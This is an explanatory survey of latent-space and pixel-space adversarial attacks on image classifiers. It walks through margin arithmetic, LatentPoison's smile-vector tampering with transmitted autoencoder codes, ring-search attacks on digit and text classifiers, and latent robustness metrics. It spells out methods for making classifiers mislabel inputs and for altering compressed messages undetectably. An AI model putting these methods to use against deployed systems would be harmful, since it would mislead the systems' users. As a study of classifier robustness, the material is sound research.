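# Latent-space attacks that overturn high-confidence classifier predictions

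## Confidence, latent space and the two kinds of attack

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "robin". It also returns a confidence between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as the chance that the label is right. An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for an input that the classifier mislabels. The best-known attacks change a picture's pixels by amounts too small to see. Another kind, which dates from about 2017, searches among the pictures that a second network, called a generator, can produce. These pictures may differ visibly from the starting one in pose, lighting or style, and the classifier may mislabel one of them even if it labelled the starting picture with a confidence of 99% or more.

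### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The largest output is the confidence. The outputs depend only on the differences between logits, because a constant added to every logit cancels in the division.

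With two classes there is a single gap, the margin m, which is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other. Softmax then shrinks to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

and, solved for the margin, m = ln(p / (1 − p)). A margin of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5. Confidences of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to margins of about 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2, so each further nine costs another 2.3 or so. A reader who sees 99% and 99.99% side by side may take the difference for rounding, yet the margin has doubled. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) makes the same complaint: softmax probabilities flatten out quickly away from the boundary between two classes, and information about how hard the input was disappears with them.

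With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the logits of the predicted class and the runner-up, and the same confidence can correspond to different margins. For a classifier with 1,000 classes and a confidence of 0.99, the margin is 4.6 if one other class has all of the remaining 1%, and 11.5 if that 1% is split equally among the other 999. The two-class formula gives the smallest margin consistent with a reported confidence.

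*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that researchers use "margin" for a gap between output scores, a distance in input space or a distance in some hidden layer, often without saying which. Here "margin" always means the gap between logits.

### Generators, latent codes and the data manifold

The generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called the latent code, into an image G(z). The set of all latent codes is the generator's latent space. Three families of generator matter for the attacks.

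A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that train against each other, as Xia, Zhang and colleagues explain in *GAN Inversion* (2021). The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. After training, the generator turns a random code into a picture. Nearby codes give similar pictures, and moving the code in certain directions changes one attribute of a face, such as its age or smile. A GAN has no part that converts a picture back into a code.

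A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which maps an image to a code, and a decoder, which serves as the generator and maps the code back to an image. It is trained to reconstruct images faithfully and to produce codes that roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution also decodes to a plausible image.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the latent diffusion model, the design behind Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder first shrinks the picture by some factor in each direction; with a factor of 8, a 256 × 256 pixel picture becomes a 32 × 32 grid with a few numbers in each cell. A diffusion model then learns to make such grids from random noise by removing the noise a little at a time, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the finished grid into a picture in one pass.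 An attacker can therefore interfere in several places. A change to the finished grid goes straight through the decoder, whereas a change to the starting noise passes through every denoising step first.

To attack a real photograph x through a generator, the attacker needs a code for it. Inversion is the search for that code:

z* = the z that minimises L(G(z), x)

where L measures the mismatch between two images, either pixel by pixel or with a measure closer to human perception. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, sort the methods for GANs into encoders, which are fast, direct optimisation of z, which reconstructs better but takes longer, and hybrids that refine an encoder's first guess. None of them is perfect. Xia and colleagues mention that encoder methods sometimes lose the identity of the person in a face photograph. This matters for reading attack results, because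 G(z*) and x are different images. If a classifier gives a photograph 99.5% and its reconstruction only 90%, a latent search that sets out from the reconstruction has a head start that the photograph's own score conceals.

Nearly every possible grid of pixel values looks like static. Realistic pictures fill only a thin region of image space, called the data manifold. A generator with d latent numbers produces images that form a d-dimensional surface in the much larger image space, and training moves that surface closer to the manifold. The fit is approximate, so the surface can miss realistic pictures and include malformed ones. Researchers long assumed that ordinary pixel attacks push an image off the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) confirmed this experimentally and also found misclassified images on the manifold, where latent-space attacks search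 for them.

### The two attacks side by side

A pixel-space attack starts from a picture x and adds a change d:

find d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε, such that the label of x + d differs from the label of x.

The double bars stand for a measure of size, commonly the largest change to any single pixel value (the max norm) or the ordinary straight-line length, and ε is the budget. A latent-space attack starts from a code z and moves to another code:

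find z′ such that the label of G(z′) differs from the label of G(z),

usually with some limit or penalty that keeps z′ near z.

The pixel attacker can change every pixel independently but only slightly, while the latent attacker can make large changes but can reach only images that the generator can produce. A tight limit on pixel changes is a reason to think that the attack was label-preserving, meaning that the correct class stayed the same. Movement in latent space provides no such assurance, because moving far enough from the latent code of a panda may produce a good picture of a gibbon, which the classifier would be right to label "gibbon".

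An attacker can also combine the two limits. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encode a photograph, adjust the code to raise the classifier's loss, and add a penalty for every pixel of the decoded picture that differs from the original by more than ε. They limit the pixels directly because clipping the code "has no principled correspondence" to a limit on pixels.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) give the usual terms in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. Black-box attackers commonly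 work around the missing gradients in one of two ways. They can query the target, as in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017), where the search tries random codes at increasing distances from the starting code and needs only the predicted label. Or they can attack a substitute classifier of their own and hope that the result also works on the target, as Shaar and colleagues do.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Rates for the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable, because an untargeted attack on a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 ways to succeed and a targeted attack has one.

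Other authors use "latent-space attack" in different senses. Guo and colleagues use it for changes to a deep network's internal representations. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses it for a change to an image's pixels, within a pixel limit, that pushes the image's encoding as far as possible from where it was. That is a pixel-space attack in the sense used above.

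### Why confidence is not a distance

It is tempting to picture a 99.9% prediction as a point deep inside its class, a long way from any flip. A linear classifier shows what is wrong with the picture. Let the margin be m(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per pixel. The margin falls fastest when x moves directly against w, and it then falls by ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, for every unit moved. The nearest flip therefore lies at a distance of

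m / ‖w‖.

Suppose the image has only two pixels, the weights are (6, 8) and the margin is 6.9, so that the confidence is 99.9%. The length of the weight vector is √(36 + 64) = 10, so the nearest flip is 6.9 / 10 = 0.69 away. Doubling the weights and b raises the margin to 13.8 and the confidence to 99.9999%, but the boundary doesn't move, so the nearest flip is still 13.8 / 20 = 0.69 away. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) distinguishes the geometric margin, which is a true distance, from the confidence margin, which is a gap between scores that depends on the scale of the weights.

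If the attacker instead has a generator whose images differ only in the first pixel, only the first weight can be used to lower the margin. The margin falls by 6 per unit moved, so the prediction flips at a distance of 6.9 / 6 = 1.15. The image, the classifier and the confidence are unchanged, but the distance to a flip has risen from 0.69 to 1.15 because the attacker has fewer directions to move in. If the generator's images varied only along the direction (8, −6), the margin would not change at all, since 6 × 8 − 8 × 6 = 0. Every latent search would fail, even though a pixel-space flip would still be only 0.69 away. A failed latent-space attack is therefore poor evidence that a prediction is stable in general.

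With several classes, the distance to the boundary with each other class is the gap in logits divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. The class with the second-highest logit may not have the nearest boundary. For example, a class that trails the predicted class by 2, with a weight difference of length 1, has a boundary 2 units away, while one that trails by 5, with a weight difference of length 10, has a boundary only half a unit away.

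Deep networks have no single weight vector, but near any given image the gradient of the margin serves the same purpose. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this gradient to attack a network. It treats the classifier as linear at the current image, takes the step that would then just reach the nearest boundary, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) shows that the resulting change is not always the smallest that would flip the label, because the smallest change must meet the boundary at a right angle and DeepFool's changes do not always do so. The changes can still be small. For the image classifier GoogLeNet, the average change to an ImageNet photograph was 0.19% as long as the image, with each treated as a list of pixel values. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, it was 20%. The results table in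 *DeepFool* omits confidence, so it does not show whether more confident predictions needed larger changes.

Within one trained network, inputs classified with higher confidence may well lie farther from the decision boundary. *Softmax is not Enough* treats the distance to the boundary as proportional to the largest logit, which seems a fair rule of thumb as long as the gradient is much the same everywhere, but in practice the relation is looser. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) works it out for one vision transformer, in the 768-dimensional space of its internal features. Any input at least 5.07 from the decision boundaries has a confidence of at least 90%, but inputs with high confidence may also lie closer than that. Guaranteeing a minimum distance from the confidence also requires a bound on how steeply the margin can fall.

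### The same step in latent space

In latent space the attacker moves z, and the quantity to bring down is m(G(z)), the margin of the decoded picture. The same first-order reasoning puts the nearest flip at about

m / ‖∇m(G(z))‖,

where the gradient is now taken with respect to z. By the chain rule this gradient has two sources: how fast the margin changes with the pixels, and how fast the pixels change with the code. (The table of the second kind of rate, one entry per pixel and latent number, is the generator's Jacobian.) The formula is a local estimate. A generator bends, and a long latent step can end somewhere quite different from where the gradient at the start pointed.

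The second source is why latent and pixel distances have different units. If the generator that moves only the first pixel moves it by 10 for each unit of z, the gradient is 60 and the prediction flips at 6.9 / 60 = 0.115 latent units. The decoded picture is still 1.15 away from the original in pixel space. The latent distance is ten times smaller only because the unit has changed, so the attack is no easier. Pixel values have a fixed scale, such as 0 to 255, whereas the scale of a latent number depends on how the generator was built and trained.

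Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) write in *Latent Space Oddity* that latent distances "lack physical units", and they tested how much this matters. They encoded handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s with a variational autoencoder and used a standard clustering method to sort the codes into three groups. The grouping scored 77.6% on a measure of agreement with the true digits when they used straight-line latent distances, and 94.3% when they measured distances through the decoder, by how much the decoded picture changes along the way. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, trained the same kind of model from scratch several times on the same data and found that the straight-line distances between groups also changed markedly from run to run. They prove that distances measured through the decoder stay the same across models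 that fit the data identically, under conditions that a variational autoencoder does not always meet.

However, *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports that the surfaces learned from two image sets, celebrity faces and street numbers, had surprisingly little curvature, so straight lines in latent space were close to the shortest paths along the surface. That may explain why moving in a straight line through latent space tends to give plausible pictures. But low curvature does not give latent distance a standard unit, because rescaling the coordinates of a flat surface leaves the surface unchanged. Comparing the sizes of attacks therefore requires the decoded pictures, since a latent step of 0.5 can change the picture by different amounts in different generators and has no fixed relation to a pixel budget of 16/255.

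### The panda and the gibbon

The best-known example in this field is a pixel-space attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers computed the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels and moved every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that raised the loss. GoogLeNet then labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two images look the same to a human.

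Their explanation is that tiny changes add up. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average size a, moving every input by ε in the unfavourable direction shifts the score by ε × a × n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε at 0.007 and an average weight of, say, 0.01, the shift is about 10.5, more than the margin of a two-class prediction made with 99.99% confidence.

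The panda is weak evidence about overturning *confident* predictions, however. A confidence of 57.7% leaves 42.3% for the other classes, so the starting margin may have been as small as 0.3. The ending confidence is more impressive, implying a margin of at least 5.0 in favour of "gibbon", but it depends partly on when the attacker stops. This attack uses its whole budget wherever the boundary lies, while DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where the new class barely leads. The panda paper's averages over whole test sets are also ending confidences. One network misclassified 89.4% of altered handwritten digits with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes, but the paper gives no starting average alongside that figure. Guo and colleagues show an example with a higher starting confidence, a robin that the classifier VGG-19 labelled correctly at 98.23% and then mislabelled after changes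 of at most 4/255 per pixel value. Their caption gives no confidence for the wrong label.

It is easy to show that the altered panda image keeps its correct label, because a step of 0.007 matches the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image file, a difference that cameras and file formats routinely discard. For the digits, the step was a quarter of the whole range from black to white, and Goodfellow and colleagues had to add that people can still read them without difficulty. Each latent-space attack needs its own evidence that the correct label still applies, which usually means showing the new pictures to people.

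Three facts are worth asking for when someone reports an overturned prediction. The first is the starting confidence, because overturning a 99.9% prediction is a different achievement from overturning a 58% one. The second is the ending confidence, which shows whether the classifier's score would have revealed the error. The third is whether the change preserved the true label, because otherwise the new prediction may not be an error. In the panda example, confidence was 57.7% before the change and 99.3% after it, and the label was preserved.

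## One vector that reverses a smile classifier's answer (LatentPoison, 2017)

Suppose a sender compresses a photograph of a face into a latent code and transmits only the code, which a receiver decodes into a picture. An attacker can alter the code in transit. In *LatentPoison*, Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) tried to make non-smiling faces decode as smiling ones, and the reverse, while keeping the receiver's classifier about as confident as before.

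Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) had already described this sender and receiver in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*. Their attacker has no access to the latent code and instead gives the sender a doctored photograph. The sender sees a kitten, but the receiver's decoder produces a picture that the attacker chose, such as a demand for payment. Creswell and colleagues' attack is a latent-space attack because it changes the code rather than the photograph.

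LatentPoison used CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled as smiling or not smiling, and held back 100 of the photographs for testing. A variational autoencoder encoded each 64 × 64 colour picture as 200 numbers, then decoded those numbers back into a picture. A separate network gave the decoded picture a smile score between 0 and 1.

### Learning the vector

The attacker uses a single list of 200 numbers, Δz, for every face, adding it to the code to produce a smile and subtracting it to remove one (which sign does which is arbitrary). Creswell and colleagues found this constant vector by minimising

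J = BCE(1 − y, ỹ) + ‖Δz‖ₚ

Here y is 1 for a smiling face and 0 for a non-smiling one, and ỹ is the smile score of the picture decoded from the altered code. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is small when the score is close to its target, here the opposite label, 1 − y. For a non-smiling face it equals −ln ỹ, so it falls from 1.90 at a smile score of 0.15 to 0.02 at 0.98. The second term keeps the vector small. The L2 penalty (p = 2) is the vector's straight-line length. The L1 penalty (p = 1) is the sum of the absolute values of its entries and tends to leave most of them near zero. The researchers expected changes to only a few entries to be harder to notice.

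LatentPoison trains the vector in three ways. The independent attack targets an autoencoder already trained without labels. The poisoning attack trains the vector and the autoencoder at the same time. "Poisoning plus class" also trains the autoencoder to produce reconstructions that a classifier labels correctly, which should make smiling more prominent in the code and so easier to tamper with. According to the paper, the attacker needs only the codes and a classifier's output, although minimising the loss used to train the vector usually also requires derivatives through the decoder. Once the vector is trained, each further attack only requires adding it to a code.

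People who edit images with generators already relied on one vector working on nearly every face. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) describes the recipe: average the codes of all faces with some attribute, subtract the average code of the faces without it, and add the difference to any code to give that face the attribute. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) made a smile vector this way from CelebA and also used it as a classifier, scoring each code by its dot product with the vector. With a variational autoencoder, this score sorted smiling from non-smiling faces with 87% accuracy, so the two groups of codes must lie largely on either side of a flat boundary.

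With a flat boundary, the margin is w·z + b, and adding Δz changes it by w·Δz for every code z. To flip a face that the classifier calls non-smiling with 99.9% confidence, the vector has to shift the margin by more than 6.9. If the same vector is added to a face called non-smiling with 85% confidence, where the margin is only 1.7, it overshoots by about 5.2 and produces a face classified as smiling with 99.4% confidence. This probably helps explain why altered faces score so high in the results. The loss may also contribute, because it keeps falling as the score rises, long after the label has changed. Creswell and colleagues also credit the near-linear latent space for their success, and the attack worked less well when they multiplied the entries of the code instead of adding to them.

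A smile vector can also change other features of a face. White's first version made faces look more male when it removed smiles, because the women in CelebA smile more often than the men (about 53% against 40%). A smile score would not reveal this side effect. White corrected it by balancing the data before taking the averages.

### The scores before and after

Creswell and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the classifier's average score for the class on each face's label before the attack, and for the opposite class after it. If the classifier wrongly gives a non-smiling face a score of 0.9 for smiling before the attack, that face counts as 0.1 in the average.

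The classifier's confidence averages 0.93 on the original non-smiling photographs. With the L2 penalty and the independent attack, it averages 0.85 on their unaltered reconstructions, so the autoencoder lowers confidence even before the attack. After the attack, the classifier labels the same faces as smiling with 0.98 confidence. In the other direction, confidence averages 0.80 on smiling photographs and 0.79 on their reconstructions, and after the attack the classifier labels them as non-smiling with 0.95 confidence. The table compares the unaltered reconstructions with the altered pictures for all six experiments.

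| Penalty | Variant | Non-smiling faces: untouched → altered to smile | Smiling faces: untouched → altered not to smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Independent | 0.85 → 0.98 | 0.79 → 0.95 |
| L2 | Poisoning | 0.87 → 0.98 | 0.88 → 0.96 |
| L2 | Poisoning plus class | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.86 → 0.96 |
| L1 | Independent | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.87 → 0.96 |
| L1 | Poisoning | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.78 → 0.91 |
| L1 | Poisoning plus class | 0.89 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

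Small differences in this table are weak evidence. In the independent attack, the penalty applies only to the vector, so it cannot affect reconstructions made without the vector. Yet smiling reconstructions average 0.79 in one row and 0.87 in the other. Something else, perhaps a separate training run, caused that 0.08 difference.

The averages also don't show how confident the classifier was about each face at the start. An average of 0.85 could mean that every face scored 0.85, or that 85% scored almost 1 and the rest almost 0. But a face that scores 0.5 or less falls at least 0.5 short of a perfect score, so an average shortfall of 0.15 means that at most 30% of the non-smiling reconstructions were already classified as smiling. By the same arithmetic, at most 4% of the altered faces were not classified as smiling. At least 66% of the faces therefore flipped.

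Poisoning plus class with the L2 penalty gives the strongest evidence about confident predictions. For the change from non-smiling to smiling, the averages of 0.96 and 0.97 mean that at least 86% of the faces flipped and roughly 60% or more started with confidence above 0.9. But no average in the paper guarantees that any face started at 0.99.

### Could the receiver notice?

In the abstract, Creswell and colleagues promise to "keep the classification probability approximately equal before and after an attack". They measure this as the gap, ε, between the scores of unaltered and altered pictures that should carry the same label. For the independent attack with the L2 penalty, unaltered smiling faces average 0.79 and faces altered to smile 0.98, a gap of 0.19.

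However, when LatentPoison names the stealthiest attack in its text, it seems to compare the same faces before and after alteration, which gives a different result from the paper's own definition. Under poisoning plus class with the L2 penalty, non-smiling faces move only from 0.96 to 0.97, so adding smiles looks stealthier than removing them. By the paper's definition, the gap is 0.11 for adding smiles and 0.00 for removing them. The definition fits the scenario better, since the receiver never sees the original version of an altered face.

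Creswell and colleagues point out that unusually high classifier scores may reveal the attack. Someone who sees many pictures and knows the usual average could plausibly notice them. A high score is much less informative for a single picture, because genuine smiles average 0.79 but may include many that score 0.98, and the paper doesn't report how much their scores vary. A receiver who distrusted every very high score might also reject the broadest real smiles.

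The paper also suggests raising an alarm when the classifier is unusually uncertain. Its own results count against this, because in all six experiments the classifier was on average at least as confident about the altered pictures as about genuine ones with the same label. An uncertainty alarm would suit the attack in *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Yener, 2026). In that attack, a dishonest relay station adds a learned disturbance to the codes of small photographs. The disturbance is trained partly to spread the classifier's probabilities evenly over the ten classes, and it cut accuracy by as much as 89% relative to an honest relay. The paper reports no confidence figures, but this training ought to lower confidence.

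The receiver could inspect the code. If each of its 200 numbers follows a standard normal distribution, 99.5% of them should lie between −2.807 and 2.807, which leaves about one outlier per code. Creswell and colleagues calculate that shifting a single number by 1 puts it outside this range with probability 0.04, shifting it by 2 with probability 0.2, and shifting it by 5 with probability 0.98. By this test, only the independent and poisoning attacks with the L2 penalty are likely to escape notice. So the L1 penalty seems to have made the attack more conspicuous, although it was meant to make it less so by changing fewer numbers.

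### A changed message or a classifier error

In the examples that Creswell and colleagues print, most of the altered faces do smile, so the classifier is right to call them smiling. The mistake is assuming that the picture it receives still shows what the sender photographed.

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) uses a hypothetical classifier that is never wrong to distinguish the two. The smallest change that turns this classifier's "3" into a "9" produces a picture of a 9, which Freiesleben calls a counterfactual. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, so a perfect classifier has none. LatentPoison would still work against a perfect smile classifier, so its success isn't evidence of a fault in the classifier.

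Kos and colleagues saw both situations with handwritten digits. In one attack, they trained a classifier on the latent codes and altered the input images until it classified their codes as "0". This worked every time, but many of the codes still decoded to something other than a zero, so the classifier was wrong about them. In another attack, they altered each image until its code was close to the average code of real zeros. Almost all of these codes decoded to zeros, so the message itself had changed. They give no confidence figures for either attack.

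It is less certain how many of the altered faces really smile. Creswell and colleagues chose their examples at random and judged most of them obvious successes. They also scored the attack with a different classifier from the one that had guided it. But they did not ask outside viewers, and they admit that some faces labeled "smiling" are not clearly smiling. A few of the flips may be true classifier errors, but counting them requires knowing the true class of every image.

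The classifier's confidence does not show whether a message was changed, because it depends only on the decoded picture. Suppose one sender photographs a smiling woman and the picture's code arrives intact. A second sender photographs her with a straight face, and the attacker adds Δz to that picture's code, which makes it identical to the first. The receiver decodes two identical pictures, which must get identical scores. No threshold can separate them, and a more accurate classifier would only give the smile a higher score. In practice the codes will not match exactly, so a large batch may show statistical differences like the gaps above, but those are differences between groups of pictures.

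The same thing can happen without an attacker. In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) compressed photographs with neural networks and found details that looked flawless but were wrong. In one picture, the number 2264-7668 came back as 2254-7664, and Google's text recognition software also read the wrong digits. A JPEG of the same size was so visibly degraded that nobody would have trusted the digits. They write that it is an open question whether anyone can detect such changes without the original.

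Some later attacks on codes, such as those in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023), are easy to spot because they are designed to ruin the decoder's output altogether, for example by making it all black. Xi and Zhu return to plausible replacements in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025). They change an intercepted code in small steps until the decoded picture matches a text such as "a photo of a tiger". They show example pictures for four modern image compressors but give no success rates or classifier scores. They add that current systems of this kind cannot verify that a code is authentic.

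A cryptographic check computed by the sender would catch LatentPoison, because the attack changes the code after it leaves the sender. It would miss the doctored photograph of Kos and colleagues, because the sender would compute the check on a code that is already wrong. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) likewise calls encryption and authentication necessary but insufficient. Different pictures can also share the same code. In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) altered pairs of different images until both compressed to the same bits.

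*SignDeepSC* (Alhaj, Tajeddine and Sarieddeen, 2026) transmits text and sends a short summary of each sentence over a separate channel. The summary gives the decoder independent information about the original, which it uses to repair the main message. Under a strong attack on the main channel, the decoded sentences scored 0.238 on a measure of overlap with the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. The score fell to 0.050 when the attacker could also make small changes to the summary.

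## Searching outward from a real image until the prediction changes

Creswell and colleagues added the same vector to every face. Searching around each image's own code should find smaller changes, because the shortest path to a different prediction varies by image. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh sample codes at increasing distances from a real image's code until the classifier's prediction changes. They wanted errors on images that might occur in practice, such as a digit with one slightly thicker stroke, rather than a digit covered in faint noise.

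### Widening rings

Zhao and colleagues first train a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that trains more stably than the original GAN, on unlabelled images. They then train a second network, the inverter I, to convert images back into codes. For images, it minimises

average of ‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + average of ‖z − I(G(z))‖

The first term is small when encoding an image and then decoding the result gives back nearly the same image, and the second is small when decoding a code and then encoding the result gives back nearly the same code.

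To attack an image x, the attacker notes its label, computes its code I(x) and looks for

z* = the z closest to I(x) for which the label of G(z) differs from the label of x.

The search for z* is trial and error. The attacker draws 5,000 random codes at distances of up to 0.01 from I(x), decodes them and runs the classifier on the results. If every label matches that of x, the attacker draws 5,000 more codes between 0.01 and 0.02 away, and so on outward. In the first ring where any label differs, the attacker keeps the code closest to I(x) that changed the label. The search works even on classifiers without gradients, but it is slow. Finding a label change at a distance of 1.6, typical for the digits below, takes 160 rings and 800,000 queries.

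A second version starts with a wide range of distances and narrows it. If it finds samples that change the prediction, the distance of the closest one becomes the new outer limit. Otherwise, it drops the inner half of the range and samples the outer half more densely. Once the range is thinner than one ring, the search steps inward ring by ring and stops after a set number of failures in a row. This version was about four times faster than the first and gave similar results.

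Both versions are meant to run until they find a flip, so an attack success rate would mean little. The distance to the flip is more useful, but it is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest flip, because random sampling can miss a closer one.

### Digits, buildings and sentences

The first targets were two classifiers of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. One was a random forest of five decision trees, with 90.45% accuracy, and the other was LeNet, a small neural network, with 98.71%. The generator made each image from a code of 64 numbers. The altered digits mostly keep the style of the originals, and the changes suggest which features the classifier relies on. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3.

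Zhao and colleagues trained a network to tell churches from towers in 64 × 64 colour photographs. The search got churches classified as towers by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or replacing a tree with a tower. In a picture of the Eiffel Tower, it replaced a woman with a building, and the prediction changed to "church". Changing this classifier's predictions is a weak demonstration of the attack, because the classifier was right only 71.3% of the time on ordinary test photographs, where guessing would score about 50%.

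The same search works on text, where small invisible changes don't exist. The classifier labels a pair of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence has a man grilling and the second has him walking his dog, which is a contradiction. A mid-strength classifier's prediction wrongly changed to "implies" when the second sentence became "The person is walking a dog."

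In other text flips, the new prediction is reasonable. A premise about a man walking among large trees neither implies nor contradicts "The man is lost in the woods". The strongest classifier switched to "contradicts" when the sentence became "The man is lost in a bed", which seems a fair answer. The weakest had wrongly called the original a contradiction, and the search moved it to the right answer. All of these flips count as successes because the search compares the new prediction only with the old one, not with the true label.

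Zhao and colleagues also ran a small survey. They made two altered versions of each of 20 digits, one against the random forest and one against LeNet, and collected 13 responses to each question. People thought 88% of the random forest versions and 71% of the LeNet versions looked handwritten. In a separate comparison with the one-step pixel attack from the panda example, people found the latent changes more natural 78% of the time. But they were not asked which digit each altered picture showed. A 4 that has turned into a good 9 also looks handwritten, so these answers are weak evidence that the changes preserved the digit's label. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes sometimes produce an image that looks like another class.

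The paper doesn't report the classifier's confidence before or after the prediction changes. A network as accurate as LeNet usually classifies most test digits with high confidence, so some of the predictions that changed very likely started above 99% confidence. The paper doesn't show which ones did, or whether they needed longer searches.

### Latent distance as a measure of robustness

The distance from the original code to the flip can be used to compare classifiers. Latent distances have no standard unit, but the comparison is fair if every classifier is tested with the same generator and inverter. On 100 test digits, the average distance was 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet, and LeNet needed the larger change for 78% of the digits. On 1,260 sentences, three text classifiers with accuracies of 62%, 70% and 89% had average distances of 0.12, 0.14 and 0.26, respectively. Zhao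 and colleagues then trained 80 digit classifiers of different sizes and found a strong correlation between accuracy and average distance. They propose using the distance to rank classifiers when no labelled test data exist.

When survey participants saw both altered versions of a digit, they judged the one made to fool the random forest closer to the original 87% of the time, which agrees with the ranking. This supports using latent distance as a rough guide to visible change, at least for one generator and simple images.

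However, random sampling probably overstates the distances, because random steps rarely point straight at the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the code has 64 numbers, even the best-aimed of 5,000 random steps lowers the margin less than half as fast as a step along the gradient. The search would then find a flip roughly twice as far away as the nearest one.

### Following the gradient

*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) replaces the random sampling with gradient steps, which require white-box access. The search lowers the correct class's score minus the highest other score until the difference is negative. The program therefore computes something like a starting margin for every image, but the paper reports neither margins nor confidences.

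They derive their measure of distance from a model of noise. Codes follow a standard normal distribution, so each number l in a code has a variance of 1. Adding independent noise of size ε raises the variance to 1 + ε², which would give codes unlike those that the generator learned to decode. Dividing by the square root of that sum repairs this:

l′ = (l + ε × noise) / √(1 + ε²)

After the division, noisy codes have the same distribution as clean ones, however large ε is. The attack keeps the division but replaces the random noise with a change the attacker chooses. The likelihood of normal noise depends only on its straight-line length, so the shortest change that flips the label is also the most likely. Buzhinsky and colleagues scale lengths so that a typical code has length 1.

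They define eight measures on this basis. Two are accuracies without an attacker, one on freshly generated images and one on reconstructions of real images. The third is the accuracy on a single image when random noise is added to its latent code, and the fourth is the size of the smallest latent change that flips the prediction for that image. The other four summarise these smallest changes over many images. They are the average size and the share of images that resist every change up to a chosen size, each calculated separately for generated and reconstructed images.

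The experiments covered digits and two sets of 128 × 128 photographs. The classifier sorts CelebA faces into female and male, and LSUN scenes into bedrooms and churches. The table compares an ordinary classifier with one trained on images with visible noise added, a substitute for adversarial training that takes less computation. The pixel column gives the typical change per pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. The latent column gives the average smallest change with ε = 1, starting from reconstructions of real images.

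| Images | Classifier | Accuracy | Pixel change needed | Latent change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.089 | 0.361 |
| Digits | Noise-trained | 99.1% | 0.170 | 0.363 |
| Faces | Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.091 |
| Faces | Noise-trained | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.084 |
| Scenes | Ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.095 |
| Scenes | Noise-trained | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.084 |

On faces, training with noise more than tripled the pixel change needed to flip a prediction but slightly reduced the latent change needed. The gap between the two kinds of robustness was even wider on scenes. Testing only with pixel attacks would therefore make the noise-trained classifiers look much safer, although latent attacks could flip them about as easily as the others. Robustness to latent changes correlated with ordinary accuracy, much as Zhao and colleagues had found. Some pixel robustness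 did remain, since the latent changes that flipped the noise-trained classifiers altered the decoded pictures more.

The latent changes for photographs are small. For about three quarters of 600 photographs, a change of no more than a tenth of a typical code's length was enough to change the ordinary face classifier's prediction. But these distances don't include the division, which moves the code towards the centre of the latent space before the search begins. When ε is 1, the division shrinks the code by 29%, which moves a typical code about three times as far as the search then does. Buzhinsky and colleagues report that the shrunken codes still decode to pictures close to the originals.

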